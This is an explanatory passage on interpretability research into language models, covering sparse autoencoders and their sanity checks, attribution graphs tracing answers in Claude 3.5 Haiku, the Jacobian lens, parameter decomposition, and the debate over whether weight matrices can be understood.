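Nearly all the weights in the digit classifier start at a pixel, whereas a weight in the language model's W1 starts at, say, the 1,207th number of the residual stream, which mixes contributions from all the earlier layers. No activation rule acts on these numbers one at a time, so there is little reason for any of them to mean something by itself. A printout of W1 would therefore show millions of connections between unlabelled quantities.

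Activations are easier to work with than weights. A researcher can run the model on a chosen text, record the residual stream and compare it with the text, then change the stream to see what happens. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, says the field turned to activations because models store their algorithms in "enormous, inscrutable matrices of parameters". It also says that reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computation that produced them.

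### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

If a layer stores features in superposition, its numbers are sums of overlapping directions, and the researcher has to find the directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in May 2024, did this for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet:

1. Record the activations x on a large amount of text.
2. Compute a value for each of a very large number of features, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ).
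3. Rebuild the activations from the features' directions dᵢ, as x′ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Adjust e, b, c and d to minimise |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term in step 4 penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every feature in use. The second term includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long.

In the pentagon code, A and C active together, each at 1, produce the same two numbers as B alone at 0.62. Both combinations reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 2λ for A and C and only 0.62λ for B, so the autoencoder identifies B even when A and C were the active features.

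Anthropic trained autoencoders of three sizes. Many features in the larger ones were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

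The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most. For a few features with simple labels, Claude 3 Opus then rated about 1,000 activating texts per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature nearly always matched the label, while those that activated it weakly included some about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. These ratings measure how reliably the feature's activity indicates that a text is about the bridge. It was harder to measure how often the feature fails to activate on such texts, although it did respond to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

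Finding the right label for a feature can take some experimenting. One feature responded to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. The researchers settled on the label "errors in code".

Researchers have tested feature labels by steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set a code-error feature to three times its usual maximum, the model invented an error message for a program that had no bug. In another test, they showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and turned up a feature for addition. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. These are good tests because the label lets researchers predict how the output should change.

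### Nearly random directions do almost as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this kind of success depends on finding the right directions. They gave every feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more.

| Test | Fully trained | Held near random |
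|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" is a bit misleading, because training could still change these features substantially. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, but concept detection reached 0.70 at one setting, the same as with full training.

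Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, could therefore still miss most of a model's features. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders rather than of the method itself, which seems right because the completely fixed directions did much worse on two of the tests.

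The features also depend on the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the higher figure doesn't show that features have become more stable.

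The 75% figure is an average over many features that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling fragments and punctuation. They weren't pure noise, because they occupied much the same subspace in every run. This resembles the two-feature code rotated by 45°, where two runs could produce the same plane but different axes within it. The unstable features may therefore have no single correct set of directions.

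### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these links, the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

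The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's fully connected layers, and put the features in place of the hidden units. For one particular prompt, they added correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong and held the attention layers' choices of where to look at the values from the original run. With all this fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum over earlier features, and the contribution of feature s to feature t is

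(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Like the ten pictures that describe the digit classifier for a single image, the graph describes one input only.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. The model completes it with "Austin". After the researchers labelled the model's features and grouped similar ones, their graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, and "capital" features activating a "say a capital" group. Together these activated "say Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

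The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce.

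Grouping the features by hand is slow, but the work is becoming automated. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model grouped the features and found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

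### What the substitute model leaves out

The biggest omission is attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, the reason is that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traced the answer B to the option marked B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

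Another gap is that nobody can interpret the correction terms. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost everything active on the scrambled words was a correction term, and they couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. If they are switched off by mistake, the model may make up an answer, and the graph will not show the cause.

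Without its corrections, the substitute is a fairly rough copy of the original model. With the best transcoder, the substitute for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right without being very confident. Even with corrections, the substitute may compute its answer differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but less similar in the layers after that.

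A transcoder has weights of its own that don't depend on the prompt, and reading those would be closer to reading the model's general rules. This worked for small sums, where the feature "say a number ending in 5" receives input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But Ameisen and colleagues found these weights mostly hard to understand, partly because of interference. Features with overlapping directions get weights between them even when they are unrelated, and such weights may do little harm if the two features are rarely active together. The weights on the digit classifier's border pixels cause the same problem.

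### Words a model is disposed to say

Anthropic's newer method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need an auxiliary network. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines a matrix J that records how a small change in the residual stream at that layer changes the residual stream at the end, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own output step ranks tokens by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say them, now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in any one prompt.

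One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list partway through the layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

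The readable part holds only a few dozen concepts at any moment and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Removing it cut multi-step reasoning to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so the information it used for that must be somewhere the swap didn't change.

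In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that are a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It shows that "spider" is present but not how the weights led from webs to spiders.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to explain that computation directly, by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

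Each piece computes one weighted sum of the inputs, v·x, and outputs it along one direction, u. In the comparing network for XOR, the first layer's weight matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A single piece can reproduce this matrix by computing x1 − x2 and sending that value to the first hidden unit and its negative to the second. Using two pieces, one for each row, is just as accurate, and then at most one piece matters on any input because ReLU sets the other unit to zero. A method therefore needs requirements beyond accuracy to choose between the two decompositions.

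Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first method in this line, which was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) followed with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The latest version, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, has four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
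- As few as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is simple.

The third requirement is the most demanding. Removing one piece at a time would make duplicates, such as the two copies of h1 in the comparing network, look unnecessary, so training searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The method also worked on attention layers, which attribution graphs don't explain. There it found pieces spread over several attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. As a proof of concept, the researchers used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

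It isn't yet clear whether this method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. An AI judge saw four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that belonged to a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, which is chance. When they used their own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, the judge was right 62% of the time. But their method drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and survive any combination of removals, so its pieces support a weaker claim about the network. They tested only one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B.

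### The dispute over "inscrutable matrices"

People disagree about what all this amounts to. Steele's essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* (2026) traces one side to the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert and their 1988 epilogue to *Perceptrons*. In Steele's account of the argument, a trained network stores what it has learned as numbers with no visible meaning, so programming it by hand is unthinkable and learning looks like the only way to program it. He finds the same idea in the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers", from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

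Steele replies that the raw bytes of a compiled program also look meaningless, yet nobody concludes that people can't write or understand software. Engineers use a decompiler to turn the bytes back into readable code. He thinks the objection confuses "can't author" with "can't understand". He counts attribution graphs and steerable features as recovered fragments of the program, but concedes that researchers find the meaning mostly in the activations rather than the weights.

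This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the look of the numbers that they have no meaning. It's weaker as a forecast, because a decompiler has advantages that readers of a trained network lack. Every machine instruction has a documented meaning, and somebody wrote the original program. AI models did decompile the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote, but that network was written to a plan. Its existence also means that Steele's remark that nobody can write weights by hand is out of date, at least for small networks. For a trained network, the source in his analogy is the training data, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons applies, since there may be no short program to recover.

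Supporters of the research don't claim to have finished it. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that people are right to be alarmed by how little developers understand their own systems, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, that the field is "well ahead of where we were five years ago". The same article explains that progress is difficult because models can contain several groups of components that do exactly the same thing, and because when researchers switch off one part, others sometimes take over its function.

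Programmers can test decompiled code by running it in place of the original. Attribution graphs come closest to allowing this test on a language model, because the transcoder behind them can run without its corrections. For the 18-layer model, the transcoder run this way gave the same next token as the original model half the time.
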